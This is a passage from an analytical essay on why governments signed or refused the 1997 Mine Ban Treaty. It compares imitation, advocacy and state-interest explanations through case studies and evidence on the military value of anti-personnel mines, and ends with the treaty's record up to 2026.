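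With those two lists, the state-interest account predicts that the states with least to lose joined, those with most to lose stayed out, and among states with similar amounts to lose, their peers' decisions made no difference. The cascade account predicts that governments that joined late had more to lose on average than those that joined early, and that whether they joined depended on how many of their peers already had.

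But late joining by the states with the most use for mines isn't enough to show imitation, because those states also join last in the example without it. The additional evidence has to come from comparing governments with different peers. If governments imitated their peers, a government in a group whose members had mostly joined should have joined sooner than one outside the group with equally little use for mines. The comparison would be stronger if the group had formed for reasons unrelated to defence, such as a shared language or colonial past.

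Testing the advocacy account requires a similar comparison between countries with and without an active national campaign. Campaigners may have set up branches where they expected support. A campaign that began by chance, say because a founder lived in the country, would therefore be stronger evidence than one in a country whose government was already leaning towards a ban.

Timing within a single government can also be informative. If a defence ministry's assessment of mines stayed the same while the cabinet reversed its position, something other than the military loss from giving up mines must have changed. We would expect ministers who were copying their peers to have asked their officials which other countries would be in Ottawa, a question that ministers who thought mines useless had little reason to ask.

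## What moved particular governments

A single government's decision usually leaves more evidence than a list of signatures, because ministers have to give reasons and the armed forces' objections often become known. Asking governments afterwards why they signed is less useful. Canada's foreign ministry tried this at the signing conference, but only 201 of the 2,400 people there filled in the survey (Collins 1998, *The Ottawa Process*). The government representatives who replied thought national campaigns had mattered less than international NGOs and the international media. Many of them came from countries without a strong national campaign, so their answers are weak evidence about countries that had one.

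Canada, South Africa, Britain, France, Japan and Australia all signed, after very different amounts of campaigning. The United States had called for a ban earlier than most of them but refused to sign. These are all prominent states, and their reasons may not explain why many small countries signed.

### Canada

Canada's policy began to shift under André Ouellet, who was foreign minister before Lloyd Axworthy. Collins, drawing on a study by Brian Tomlin, reports that Ouellet thought it futile to pay for mine clearance while armies kept laying new mines. He wanted to destroy Canada's stockpile and back an American proposal at the United Nations for a moratorium on exports. The defence minister, David Collenette, blocked both and eventually accepted only a Canadian moratorium.

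Ouellet then said publicly that, in his personal view, mines should be illegal everywhere. Robert Lawson, an official in his ministry, faxed the transcript of his remarks to Mines Action Canada, whose supporters sent Ouellet's office many messages congratulating him on Canada's new policy. Canada didn't have a new policy yet, but the messages presumably made it harder to defend the old one.

It isn't clear that the campaign changed Ouellet's mind. Campaigners were telling him that the policy contradicted itself, but he could have seen that from his own budget for mine clearance. The campaign clearly did give him evidence of public support, through the letters it organised, which he could use against a defence minister he had failed to persuade. The foreign ministry was also divided. Its human security division favoured a ban, while its arms control division had the support of the defence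 department. So the campaign's partner was only one part of the ministry. Hynek's suspicion that officials used the campaigners is partly right here, although the officials used them mainly against colleagues, and the campaigners got what they wanted.

Axworthy became Canada's foreign minister in January 1996, and that October he invited governments to sign a treaty. The fifty governments that had just endorsed the Ottawa declaration had agreed to much less. According to Collins, many diplomats criticised the invitation, and all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had publicly opposed using the Ottawa process to reach a ban.

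Axworthy therefore had no majority to imitate, and most powerful states opposed him. Canada did have something to gain. Christopher Kirkey, who studied both Canadian and American policy on the treaty, argued at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, that Canada wanted a role as a country that contributes to world order. Canada also gave up little for its own defence, since its only land border was with the United States. But these facts had been true for years, so the alliance between campaigners and a few officials better explains why Canada acted in 1996.

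The alliance was less secure than it looked. In the summer of 1997 Axworthy told a magazine that there might be room for some exception to meet American concerns about Korea. In July a foreign ministry official told Mines Action Canada that he could perhaps understand exceptions for difficult places such as Korea and Cuba. Celina Tuttle, the coalition's coordinator, replied, "If you're thinking about blinking, you're going to blink!" At Oslo, Canada supported giving the United States more time to negotiate. Valerie Warmington, who chaired the coalition and sat on the Canadian delegation, alerted her colleagues in Ottawa, who put out a press release accusing Canada of selling out.

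The final treaty contained no exception for Korea. Collins tells this story from the campaigners' side, and Mines Action Canada can't take all the credit, since other governments at Oslo also rejected the American demands. But campaigners inside the delegation learned of the concession early enough to attack it in public. *From Outside Contributors to Inside Participants* (Hill 2008), a law thesis based partly on interviews with participants, describes this as one of the ways NGOs helped the governments that wanted a ban. NGOs passed on information, shamed waverers, and sometimes did jobs that governments could not do on their own.

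### South Africa

South Africa reached its ban in several steps. In 1994 the last apartheid government suspended exports of all landmines, according to South African History Online's *South Africa completes destroying its stockpile anti personnel mines*. In May 1996 its successor, led by the African National Congress (ANC), banned the export of anti-personnel mines and told the army to stop using them pending a review of their military value.

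South African officials had first hoped to keep "smart" mines, which destroy themselves after a set time, and give up only the long-lived ones. By late 1996 they supported a global ban on every type. Pieter Swanepoel, a foreign affairs official, confirmed the change to the Mail & Guardian newspaper. Noel Stott of the national campaign told the paper that he welcomed the direction but also wanted a ban on production. Military veterans signed a letter from the campaign to President Mandela, as University of Pennsylvania's *South Africa* (1996) records.

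South Africa's cabinet banned the use, development, production and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines on 19 February 1997, with immediate effect. The defence minister, Joe Modise, announced the decision the next day, shortly before the ICBL's conference opened in neighbouring Mozambique. Africa Confidential's *Seeds of death* reported that South Africa would destroy its 160,000 anti-personnel mines but keep its anti-vehicle mines and continue research into smart mines. Those exceptions look like concessions to an army that had wanted to keep more.

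According to Green Left's *South Africa bans landmines* (1997), Modise endorsed the Red Cross position that the humanitarian harm of landmines far outweighed any strategic advantage. The ICBL had made the same argument. Modise did not call the weapon useless. In a later statement, published by Polity, the government also credited close work with the national campaign. This praise is weak evidence on its own, because a government has reasons to flatter its activists. But some of these activists had worked with the ministers against apartheid, so they had better access than campaigners in most countries. The veterans' letter to Mandela also showed the government that some people with military experience supported the campaign.

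The state-interest account also explains part of South Africa's decision. The country's wars in neighbouring states were over, and it had little reason to expect an invasion. But that had been true since at least 1994, and the government still thought the value of landmines worth reviewing in 1996. Lower military need made the ban possible, but the campaign helps explain why it came in February 1997.

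Imitation explains less of South Africa's decision, because it came three months before the number of supporters reached sixty. Mandela received the veterans' letter, but Modise publicly announced the policy and made the arguments for it. Mandela's influence is easier to see in what followed than in the decision. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that his standing made South Africa's example hard for other African governments to dismiss, and South Africa went on to chair the Oslo conference.

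### Britain

In 1993 the American diplomat Karl Inderfurth told a British colleague at the United Nations that the United States would call for the "eventual elimination" of landmines. The colleague called it a gimmick. Inderfurth tells the story in a collection of interviews by ADST, which records the memories of American diplomats. He credits Diana, Princess of Wales, with much of Britain's later change of mind.

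Diana visited Angola with the British Red Cross in January 1997, met people injured by mines and walked beside a minefield in body armour. The British ambassador in Angola treated the trip as an immediate success in dispatches released by the National Archives (Jersey Evening Post, *Diana pleased with 1997 landmines visit despite distraction, files show*, 2020). The visit put the Conservative government on the defensive. On 12 February an MP demanded to know why ministers did not fully support the Ottawa process. The minister David Davis replied that the government already wanted a global ban, and he quoted the leader of Diana's delegation in support of the measures the government had taken the year before (Hansard, 1997).

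The visit made the government explain its policy but not change it. The policy changed after Labour won the election of 1 May. On 21 May the new foreign and defence secretaries, Robin Cook and George Robertson, banned the manufacture and trade of anti-personnel mines and promised to destroy Britain's stocks by 2005 or sooner. They also suspended use by British forces and said Britain would take part in the Ottawa process. Their statement, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *New UK Landmines Policy* (1997), said they were honouring an election pledge. In Hansard's *Land Mines*, Cook calls it a manifesto commitment.

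This sequence points to the change of government as the immediate cause. Diana may still have helped indirectly, since Labour published its manifesto in April, after her trip to Angola, and the publicity would have made the promise awkward to drop. But her trip doesn't explain why the previous government resisted for more than three months after it, while Labour acted within three weeks of taking office.

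The Independent reported that service chiefs had pressed for an exception to the suspension, and they got one. According to Hansard (1997), the government could lift the suspension if a particular operation would otherwise put British troops at risk, and it would then have to report the decision to Parliament. The chiefs evidently thought mines might be useful one day, but they settled for a clause covering an emergency that nobody could yet specify. Cook himself said that mines had "limited military use".

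Robertson removed the exception in the summer of 1998. The Irish Times' *Total landmine ban comes into force as Diana tribute* describes the move as a tribute to Diana, who had died the previous August. But Parliament ratified the treaty the same week, and the treaty forbids use in any circumstances and allows no reservations. Britain would have had to give up the exception once the treaty took effect, so the wish to honour Diana can have brought the date forward by only some months.

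### France

France also kept an emergency exception at first and then dropped it. It suspended mine exports in 1993 and production in 1995. In a statement it circulated at the United Nations in 1996, it renounced the use of every type of anti-personnel mine, everywhere and indefinitely, unless the government decided that mines were absolutely necessary for the safety of French forces. The right-wing government of the time presented this to the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, as a step towards a total ban.

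The left won France's parliamentary election on 1 June 1997. On 23 June, the day before the Brussels conference opened, the new government promised to give up all use of landmines, without exception, by the end of 1999. A written answer published by the Assemblée nationale gives the terms. Judging by those dates alone, France seems to have followed the same pattern as Britain, with a new government changing policy soon after an election.

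But much of the change had come before the election. In *Britain's new approach to the world*, Cook (1997) told his party conference that he had flown to Paris and Bonn in his first week in office and agreed with both governments to work for a treaty. The right still governed France that week. Cook was boasting to a friendly audience, and he mentioned the export, import and production of mines but not their use. Even so, his account suggests that the outgoing French government was willing to join a common effort with Britain and Germany.

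President Jacques Chirac, of the right, also stayed in office. In October he urged the forty or so leaders at a Council of Europe summit in Strasbourg to sign the treaty, according to an Assemblée nationale document. After the signing, the left-wing foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, praised the NGOs in parliament, including Handicap International. Richard Cazenave, an opposition deputy, interrupted to credit Chirac, according to the Assemblée nationale record. Each man had a motive for giving credit as he did, but the policy did have supporters in both camps.

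In its last step, France therefore gave up only an exception that its army could not use without the government's permission. The state-interest account explains why France gave it up so easily. The timing fits imitation better, since France acted shortly after talks with two of its closest peers and just before a conference where many governments would declare their positions. Cook's trip also illustrates Finnemore and Sikkink's claim that supporters actively recruit others, though the recruiting government had only just changed sides itself.

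### Did elections matter?

Price argued in 1998 that few governments acted for electoral reasons. Britain and France both announced a new policy about three weeks after a change of government, but that timing doesn't show that they did so to win votes.

There is little evidence that governments banned mines to win votes. Labour put the ban in its manifesto, so it must have expected at least some voters to approve, but it won by a landslide and mines are unlikely to have decided many seats. In France the two main camps had already moved towards a ban. The 1996 Gallup poll found wide support for signing, but people who agree with a policy may not care enough to vote on it.

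The British election replaced ministers who opposed joining the Ottawa process with ministers who had promised a ban. All three accounts have trouble explaining the effect of this change. The social pressure that Finnemore and Sikkink describe builds as more states join, and would not usually double within a month in one country. Neorealists treat changes of party as irrelevant. The advocacy account does best, because campaigners can win over an opposition party and wait for it to take office, but their success then depends on an election they do not control.

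The same thing can happen without an election. Axworthy had been in his post for nine months when he issued his invitation, and Japan's change followed a cabinet reshuffle. A new minister has no earlier speeches against a ban to defend. These are only a handful of cases, and plenty of new ministers must have taken office in those years without changing mine policy. Even so, a campaign that has failed to persuade a minister may do better to prepare for that minister's successor.

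### Japan and Australia

Japan is the best example of imitation. Human Rights Watch's *Mine Ban Treaty Faces Significant Threats* (2025) says the government was reluctant throughout the Ottawa process and credits its reversal to Keizo Obuchi. He became foreign minister in September 1997 and said on 19 September, the day after the Oslo conference adopted the treaty, that Japan should sign.

Keizo Obuchi argued that Japan could not consistently help Cambodia to remove mines while approving of mines for its own defence. The Japan Times' *Obuchi favors signing of land mine ban treaty* (1997) reported that Japan held about a million mines, and predicted that agreement would not be easy because people had long considered them an effective defence. The government did agree in time for the signing. The Japan Times' *Obuchi will go to Canada to sign mine ban pact* (1997) quoted its spokesman, Kanezo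 Muraoka, as saying that Japan had to do all it could to help with mine clearance "as a member of the international community". In his speech at the ceremony, *Address by Mr. Keizo Obuchi*, Obuchi admitted that the decision had not been easy because it was so closely tied to national security.

Obuchi's argument is almost the same as Ouellet's, which had failed to persuade Canada's defence minister a few years earlier. Any of Obuchi's recent predecessors could have made it too. But by September 1997 the treaty had a final text and most of Japan's peers had committed themselves. In July, Human Rights Watch's *Retired Generals Renew Call Total Antipersonnel Mine Ban* (1997) had already listed more than 100 governments behind the Ottawa process, including Canada, France, Germany and Italy. Britain had joined too, leaving Japan and the United States as the only G7 members that had not.

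Japan's choice is more striking because Clinton had announced on 17 September, two days before Obuchi spoke, that the United States would not sign. Japan relied on the United States for its defence, so a realist might have expected it to use the American refusal as an excuse not to sign.

Domestic pressure was probably weaker in Japan than in Canada or Britain, since the Gallup poll had found less support for signing in Japan than in any other country it covered. But Japan did have campaigners, and an article in the magazine *For A Change* called the signing a victory for civil society, members of parliament and "enlightened military officers". Its author was a supporter who was already planning the next stage of the campaign. *Why Japan Signed the Mine Ban Treaty*, a scholarly study by Adachi, also examines the influence of NGOs. An official who took part wrote an insider's account, and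 the table of contents in Indigo's *How Did Japan Accede to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* includes NGOs, the legislature and American policy as well as the executive. The number of other countries signing therefore doesn't fully explain Japan's decision. Most likely, a sympathetic minister took office when staying out had become conspicuous, and so could win an argument that others would have lost a year earlier.

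Australia also committed itself late. It suspended its forces' use of anti-personnel mines in April 1996, a month after a change of government, but it preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament and decided to sign the Ottawa treaty only near the end of 1997. Imitation could explain the delay, but there is a simpler explanation that fits as well. Australia has no land border to mine, and once the Ottawa process had produced a treaty, it had little reason to hold out for another forum. It had also lost soldiers to its own minefield in Vietnam, which can't have made the weapon easier to defend, though it is uncertain whether anyone in Canberra had that in mind in 1997.

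### The United States

For several years the United States did more for a ban than most of the countries that later signed. Senator Patrick Leahy started the effort with the export moratorium of 1992. In July 1993 Inderfurth and Madeleine Albright, then the American ambassador to the United Nations, visited peacekeeping operations in Cambodia and Somalia. According to their briefing papers, one in every 236 Cambodians was a mine victim. Inderfurth and Albright decided to sponsor a UN resolution against exports and strengthened it each year. By 1996 the text called for a binding agreement to ban the weapon altogether.

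The armed forces had not agreed to this. Inderfurth admits that "we actually got ahead of ourselves", and the conflict became visible in 1996. That March, the country's top general, John Shalikashvili, ordered a review, according to Kirkey's *Washington's response to the Ottawa Land Mines Process*, which draws on interviews with American negotiators. The resulting policy, announced in May, kept the goal of an eventual ban. The United States would destroy its long-lived mines by 1999, except for more than a million reserved for Korea. It would keep using smart mines until it had alternatives or until a global agreement eliminated mines.

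American officials then tried to keep the Ottawa conference of October 1996 from producing anything binding. One of them told Kirkey that a deadline such as the year 2000 seemed "wholly artificial". When Axworthy set an even earlier one without warning, officials in the State and Defense departments felt ambushed. The Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* reports that the administration kept its distance from the Ottawa process even though the public, Congress and many of its own officials strongly supported a ban. Resentment may have contributed, but the objections the United States took to Oslo were specific and mostly military.

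When President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign the mine ban treaty, the first reason he gave was Korea, where 37,000 American soldiers and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of a million, 27 miles from Seoul. He wanted a transition period to replace the mines there and find other ways to protect American troops (Clinton 1997, *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*).

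His second objection was about American mixed munitions, in which small anti-personnel mines protect the anti-tank mines. The treaty banned these but allowed other armies' anti-handling devices, which do the same job but are built into the anti-tank mine. Robert Beecroft, a State Department official, complained to ADST that it should not have mattered how the parts were connected.

The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* reports that the treaty's drafters refused exceptions because they did not want to open loopholes, and because they were reluctant to exempt an expensive American weapon while banning the cheap mines that poor countries could make themselves. Some Americans also disputed the military case. In July 1997 Human Rights Watch and a veterans' group used fifteen volumes of US Army documents to challenge the need for exceptions for Korea and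 smart mines, and retired generals again called for a total ban. How much the military would lose was therefore a matter of judgement, and the institution making that judgement wanted to keep the weapon.

Although the United States refused to sign, social pressure did change what it offered. Clinton said that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed their position three times to bring the country closer to the others. He ordered the Pentagon to develop alternatives to mines by 2003, and by 2006 for Korea. When a reporter asked if it pained him to be in the company of Russia, China, Iran and Iraq, he insisted that "we're not in their company". Finnemore and Sikkink would expect this discomfort.

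Clinton met Leahy on the day of the announcement and praised him as a worldwide leader on the issue. Leahy's work explains why the United States moved so early, but as a senator he could not make the president overrule the Joint Chiefs on the safety of their troops.

The British and French armed forces objected too, but ministers in London and Paris satisfied them with national exceptions for emergencies, which they could later drop without asking anyone. The United States wanted its exceptions in the treaty, where other governments could refuse them. It was also thinking of Korea in particular. Alan Blinken, the American ambassador to Belgium, told Belgian ministers that he would sign on the spot if they sent 37,000 of their own soldiers to replace the Americans there, and he recalls that this ended the meeting. Belgium had been the first country to ban mines, and its leaders could do so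 without preparing for a war like the one the United States might have to fight in Korea.

| Case | Cascade account | Advocacy account | State-interest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Poor fit: it acted before most others and against the great powers | Good fit: campaigners and sympathetic officials worked against the defence ministry | Partial fit: no threatened border, and prestige to gain |
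| South Africa | Poor fit for its own decision, though its example may have moved others | Good fit: close ties to ministers, and support from military veterans | Partial fit: its border wars were over, but that was already true in 1994 |
| Britain | Partial fit: it changed near the supposed tipping point, but because of an election | Good fit if the campaign secured Labour's pledge; publicity alone had failed | Partial fit: the service chiefs settled for an emergency exception |
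| France | Good fit for the timing of the last step | Partial fit: NGOs had supporters on both sides of politics | Good fit for the ease of the last step |
| Japan and Australia | Best fit of the six, especially for Japan | Partial fit: Japanese campaigners existed but had less public support | Good fit for Australia; weaker for Japan, which valued its mines |
| United States | Explains the concessions but not the refusal | Explains the early lead but not the refusal | Best fit of the six: Korea and the mixed anti-tank systems |

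## How much military value the signatories gave up

The state-interest account assumes that the governments that signed lost little by giving up anti-personnel mines, and that the governments that refused had more to lose. Both assumptions are hard to check, because few armies had ever assessed the military value of their mines. When the historian Geoffrey Best searched the main military libraries on behalf of the Red Cross in late 1995, he found hardly anything on how well the mines had worked in battle.

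### The Red Cross study

Best did his search as research for the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996). Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, wrote most of the text. He had worked in combat engineering and weapons research before advising the United Nations on mine clearance, and he also produced the estimate of more than 200 million mines worldwide. Blagden reviewed 26 conflicts, from North Africa in 1942 to the month-long border war between Ecuador and Peru in 1995, and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major role in the outcome. He found that they had at most marginal tactical value, and only under demanding conditions.

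One of those conditions is that soldiers watch the minefield constantly and can fire on anyone who enters it. The Rhodesian army laid a barrier against guerrillas in the 1970s but soon stopped watching its whole length. Guerrillas with shovels crossed the first belt, 25 metres wide, in about two hours. The army widened the barrier to 300 metres and then to two kilometres, but the guerrillas still got across.

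Blagden also doubted that anti-personnel mines were useful for the job armies most often give them, which is to stop enemy engineers from lifting anti-tank mines by hand. Modern armies clear a path with tank-mounted ploughs or explosive-filled hoses, so nobody has to lift the mines by hand. In the 1991 Gulf War, American planners expected the First Infantry Division to need 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions, but it took two.

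Eight officers met in Geneva in February 1996 and unanimously endorsed Blagden's conclusions. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed them. In 2004, ten officers again reviewed the ICRC study, *Anti-personnel landmines, Friend or Foe?*, and reaffirmed it in a statement with the same title. They went further than the study, calling the use of anti-personnel mines unjustifiable under any circumstances.

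These endorsements are weaker evidence than they seem. In January 1994 the ICRC had consulted another group of military experts, who were just as unanimous that mines were legitimate weapons with no viable alternative. Those were national experts describing their own forces' practice, while the officers who endorsed the study in 1996 did so in a personal capacity. The ICRC had also called for a total ban in February 1994, before it commissioned the study, so officers who disagreed had little reason to endorse it.

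The 55 officers on the list came from 19 countries, all of which except India went on to sign the treaty. Twelve of the officers were Peruvian, and none came from the United States, Russia, China, Israel, Finland or either Korea. So the list is good evidence that many officers in the countries that joined thought they could manage without mines, but it provides almost no evidence about military opinion in the countries that refused.

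Blagden also judged mines by whether they decided wars, a very high standard that few small weapons meet. A commander wants to know how many more soldiers he would lose without mines, or how many more he would need to hold the same front, and the study has no figures for either. The US Army claimed in August 1995 that mines saved its soldiers' lives, and it called them a "force multiplier", meaning that they let a smaller force do the work of a larger one. Blagden found no conventional war that supported this. But he used only public sources, which by his own account barely discussed the question, so his finding doesn't show that mines worked badly.

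Australia's defence minister, Ian McLachlan, complained about a different passage, in which Blagden wrote that no foreign army in Vietnam had kept full records of its minefields. McLachlan replied that Australian engineers had scrupulously fenced, marked and recorded theirs, and had cleared them before leaving. The ICRC printed his letter in the study. He defended the way Australia had used mines but did not claim they had been worth using, which would have been difficult after the losses Australian troops had suffered from their own barrier minefield.

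In a talk in Vilnius, Blagden (2004, *Anti-personnel Landmines*) said he had gone from teaching how useful mines are to advising governments not to use them, which he called "quite a conversion". He had left the army in 1988 and gone into mine clearance in 1991, so his view may have changed because he had seen what mines did to civilians. That would be a good reason to support a ban, but not to think mines work less well.

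### The Pentagon's study and the case for Korea

The Pentagon itself commissioned a study that is harder to dismiss. Stephen Biddle directed it at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, and wrote it with Julia Klare and Jaeson Rosenfeld. In the passages the ICRC quotes, *The Military Utility of Landmines* (Biddle 1994) concludes that anti-personnel mines are much less useful than anti-tank mines. For anti-personnel mines to be too valuable even to discuss in arms control, the army with the mines would have to be defending. The attackers would have to get close to the defenders, leave their vehicles and assault on foot, and the infantry would have to move independently of the armour. Biddle and his colleagues thought it "far from obvious" that future wars would look like this.

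This supports the state-interest account more than Blagden's survey does, because it predicts which countries would object to a ban. A country that expects to defend a fixed line against a large army attacking on foot would lose the most from one. In 1997, most governments did not expect to fight that kind of war.

Korea comes closer to that description than almost anywhere else. In the war of 1950 to 1953, both sides used mainly anti-personnel mines, because the North Korean and Chinese forces had few tanks and many infantry. UN commanders considered their minefields vital, but Chinese troops crossed them in mass attacks and dug up the mines for their own use. Shelling and rain destroyed the fences. Australian soldiers walked into an unrecorded Canadian minefield and suffered five casualties. Some patrols were too afraid to use the safe lanes through their own mines and stopped at the edge.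 Alfred Gray, a former head of the US Marine Corps, said he knew of no case, in Korea or any later war he had seen, in which American mines had really channelled the enemy into a trap.

This history weakens the case for mines in Korea but does not defeat it. Seoul is so close to the border that a few hours' delay could matter a great deal, and even Blagden accepts that minefields delay an attack. Opponents of mines in Congress allowed for this argument. A law sponsored by Senator Leahy and signed by Clinton in early 1996 was to suspend American use of mines for a year from 1999, but it exempted international borders and demilitarised zones such as the one between the two Koreas.

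The fifteen retired officers who wrote to Clinton in April 1996 disagreed with the serving chiefs about how much the army needed landmines. They called a ban militarily responsible as well as humane. One of them, James Hollingsworth, had commanded the American and South Korean corps that guarded the approaches to Seoul. Campaigners had recruited them, so the letter isn't evidence of what most officers thought. But it shows that people who had planned for a war in Korea could disagree about what mines contributed. Unlike the retired officers, the Joint Chiefs would have had to answer for the casualties if a ban proved to be a mistake.

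Other defenders of American mines based their case on what other states would do. *Why A Global Ban On Land Mines Won't Work*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, argued that American mines deactivate themselves and so don't cause the humanitarian problem. It also argued that giving them up would disarm the United States while rogue states kept theirs. That second argument is the realists' worry about relative gains, which applies poorly to mines because a minefield protects its owner against soldiers whether or not those soldiers have mines of their own. American forces in Korea would therefore have lost the same protection if North Korea had signed too.

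### Which signatories gave something up

Some signatories gave up almost no military value. The ICRC reports that some states had never bought anti-personnel mines. Even while fighting insurgents, the Philippine government barred its army from using them because it wanted the villagers on its side.

Other signatories gave up real capabilities. Britain had a launcher called Ranger that could fire 1,296 mines in a minute, according to a figure Rutherford cites. Producers also lost some business, though little of it came from simple mines, which cost as little as $3 each. More advanced systems were worth more. The United States had built mines scattered by aircraft and artillery into its plans for both attack and defence, which helps explain why its army resisted harder than armies that mainly had old stocks to discard.

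Croatia is one of the hardest cases for the state-interest account because it joined the ban so soon after a war. But that war had given it reason to doubt the military value of mines. Serb forces had mined the front lines in Krajina, and by the ICRC's account those mines gave them little or no protection when the Croatian army attacked in August 1995. Croatia also had an estimated 2.5 million mines left to clear.

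Sweden and Finland make a more telling pair. In the mid-1990s defence officials in both countries maintained that anti-personnel mines were essential against an invasion, and for both the only plausible invader was Russia. Sweden signed in 1997 and Finland did not. Finland shares a land border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, and Sweden has none, so the difference is what the state-interest account would predict. But Swedish officials had called the mines essential too, and their government signed anyway. A ministry's claim that it needs a weapon is therefore a poor measure of need. (The commander of Sweden's army had already said in 1994 that the mines were not vital.)

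Rutherford offers a rougher test of the same idea, by region. He counted the states that had not signed by March 1999:

| Region | States that had not signed | All states in the region | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa | 12 | 17 | 71% |
| Asia-Pacific | 21 | 35 | 60% |
| Africa | 8 | 48 | 17% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 4 | 43 | 9% |
| Americas | 2 | 35 | 6% |

A realist would say that governments refused to sign where they felt threatened, and the extreme cases fit that explanation. The two states in the Americas that hadn't signed, the United States and Cuba, faced each other across a fortified line at Guantánamo Bay.

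The figure for Europe and Central Asia is too low. At least seven countries there were outside the treaty in March 1999: Russia, Turkey, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Belarus and Georgia. The correction supports the realists' explanation, since Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Georgia all border Russia and had reason to fear it.

Other details fit their argument less well. Ecuador and Peru had scattered tens of thousands of mines along their border in 1995 and had still not settled the dispute when both signed. The Asia-Pacific total also includes Tonga and Tuvalu, which had no use for mines and hadn't got round to joining, so some of the 60 per cent reflects indifference rather than military need.

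The regions differed in more than the danger they faced. The Middle East had few democracies in the 1990s, and Karlas found that democracies ratify weapons treaties more readily. Campaigners could also work more freely in Latin America than in Syria or Saudi Arabia. The table is compatible with the state-interest account, but it can't show that fear of attack, rather than the type of government or the lack of a campaign, kept the Middle East out of the treaty.

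### What the war in Ukraine has added

The fighting in Ukraine since 2022 has made Blagden's conclusions look too general. In summer 2023, Ukrainian brigades attacked in the south with Western tanks and mine-clearing vehicles and bogged down in Russian minefields. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London, reported that Russian engineers had deepened their standard minefields from 120 metres to up to 500. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, wrote that November that Russian drones watched over the minefields and directed fire onto the teams trying to clear them.

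A few drone operators can watch many kilometres of minefield, which removes an old weakness. Rhodesia's barrier failed when the army could not keep soldiers watching all of it. Unlike Ukraine's forces, the coalition that broke through Iraq's minefields so quickly in 1991 also controlled the air.

Much of this evidence concerns anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows. Russian troops laid them together with anti-personnel mines, so it is hard to tell how much the anti-personnel mines added. The better evidence on anti-personnel mines comes from November 2024, when the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine. Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, explained that Russian forces were now leading their attacks with infantry on foot instead of armoured vehicles. Biddle and his colleagues had listed assaults on foot among the conditions in which anti-personnel mines would be most valuable.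 Ukraine accepted the mines while still a member of the treaty, although a Ukrainian officer had been in the group that declared in 2004 that nothing could justify them.

This evidence shows that the value of anti-personnel mines depends heavily on the enemy and the battlefield, though not that they can win a war. A government that judged them dispensable in 1997 could therefore have been right at the time and wrong later.

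### Did the campaign make mines cheap to give up?

Some armies had decided against mines without pressure from campaigners. In 1988 South African engineers talked their commanders out of a 30-kilometre minefield in northern Namibia, arguing that it would take months to lay and that an attacker could drive round it in half an hour. The Indian army chose not to lay anti-personnel mines along the border with Pakistan in peacetime, although they might have reduced infiltration slightly. Zimbabwe's army did not use them when it guarded roads and pipelines in Mozambique, even though many of its soldiers had used mines as guerrillas. All of these examples come from the ICRC study, and the ICRC was looking for such cases, but the armies decided for practical reasons, and at least the South African and Zimbabwean cases began before the ICBL existed.

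Mines had little military value in many kinds of war before the campaign began, but most governments hadn't noticed. In early 1996, by the ICRC's account, most European countries were still trying to keep mines and said they saved soldiers' lives. Defence ministries seldom offered evidence, because nobody had ever required it. Austria, Belgium, Canada, the Philippines and Switzerland did review the military value of their mines, and the ICRC attributes those reviews to political pressure. All five concluded that the mines' limited usefulness did not justify the harm.

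Two later studies suggest how little governments knew about the military value of mines when they made their decisions. Friesen (1999), a report for Canada's defence department, set out to determine how losing anti-personnel mines would affect land operations, almost two years after Canada had signed the treaty. US researchers looking for alternatives to mines wanted replacements that would frighten enemy soldiers as much as mines do, but according to *The Psychological Effects*, they first had to find out how mines affect soldiers psychologically.

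In the inequality that describes a government's choice, *b* + *s*(*n*) > *c*, the term *c* is the military loss as the government estimates it. Before the campaign, most defence ministries had a high estimate that they had never tested. Campaigners made them defend it in public and found respected officers to dispute it, and in most countries the estimate then fell closer to the actual loss. On this reading, the state-interest account is mostly right about what governments stood to lose, and the advocacy account is right about why they found out when they did.

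It also explains why the same arguments achieved so little with the United States over Korea, or with Finland. Campaigners could correct an exaggerated estimate of the value of mines, but they could do much less where the army expected the kind of attack that mines still worked against. European members that joined when they felt safe could come to value mines more highly if the threat returned, and in 2025 several of them gave notice that they were leaving.

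## Conduct since 1997: members, holdouts and withdrawals

No government left the Mine Ban Treaty until five European members withdrew in 2025. But most members had no use for mines, so the ban was easy for them to keep. The informative cases are the governments that had some reason to want mines, meaning members that were at war or feared one, and the great powers that never joined.

### The record in 2026

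The treaty had 162 members when the ICBL published its yearly survey in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined since the start of 2025, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had left. The net loss of two members understates the change, because Poland has one of the largest armies in Europe and the Marshall Islands have none.

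Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, but some badly missed their deadlines. Greece should have finished by 2008, but in December 2025 it had just destroyed another 81,000 mines and sent more than 260,000 to Croatia for destruction, according to Transcend Media Service (2025). Ukraine missed its deadline in 2010 and still had about three million mines when Russia invaded in 2022. Neither government faced much more than criticism for the delay.

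Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 15 states that produce anti-personnel mines or keep the option of doing so. The campaign counted 16 in 1999, so there has been little net progress on production since the treaty's first years.

Clearance has gone better. Members and others cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Osijek031's *Uništeno više od 63.000 mina! Hrvatska i službeno bez minske opasnosti* reports that Croatia finished its clearance in February 2026. Croatia found just over 63,000 anti-personnel mines in nearly three decades, although a 1990s estimate had put the country's total number of mines at 2.5 million. Clearance cost more than 1.2 billion euros, most of it from Croatia's own budget. Foreign aid can therefore explain only part of what Croatia gained by belonging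 to the treaty.

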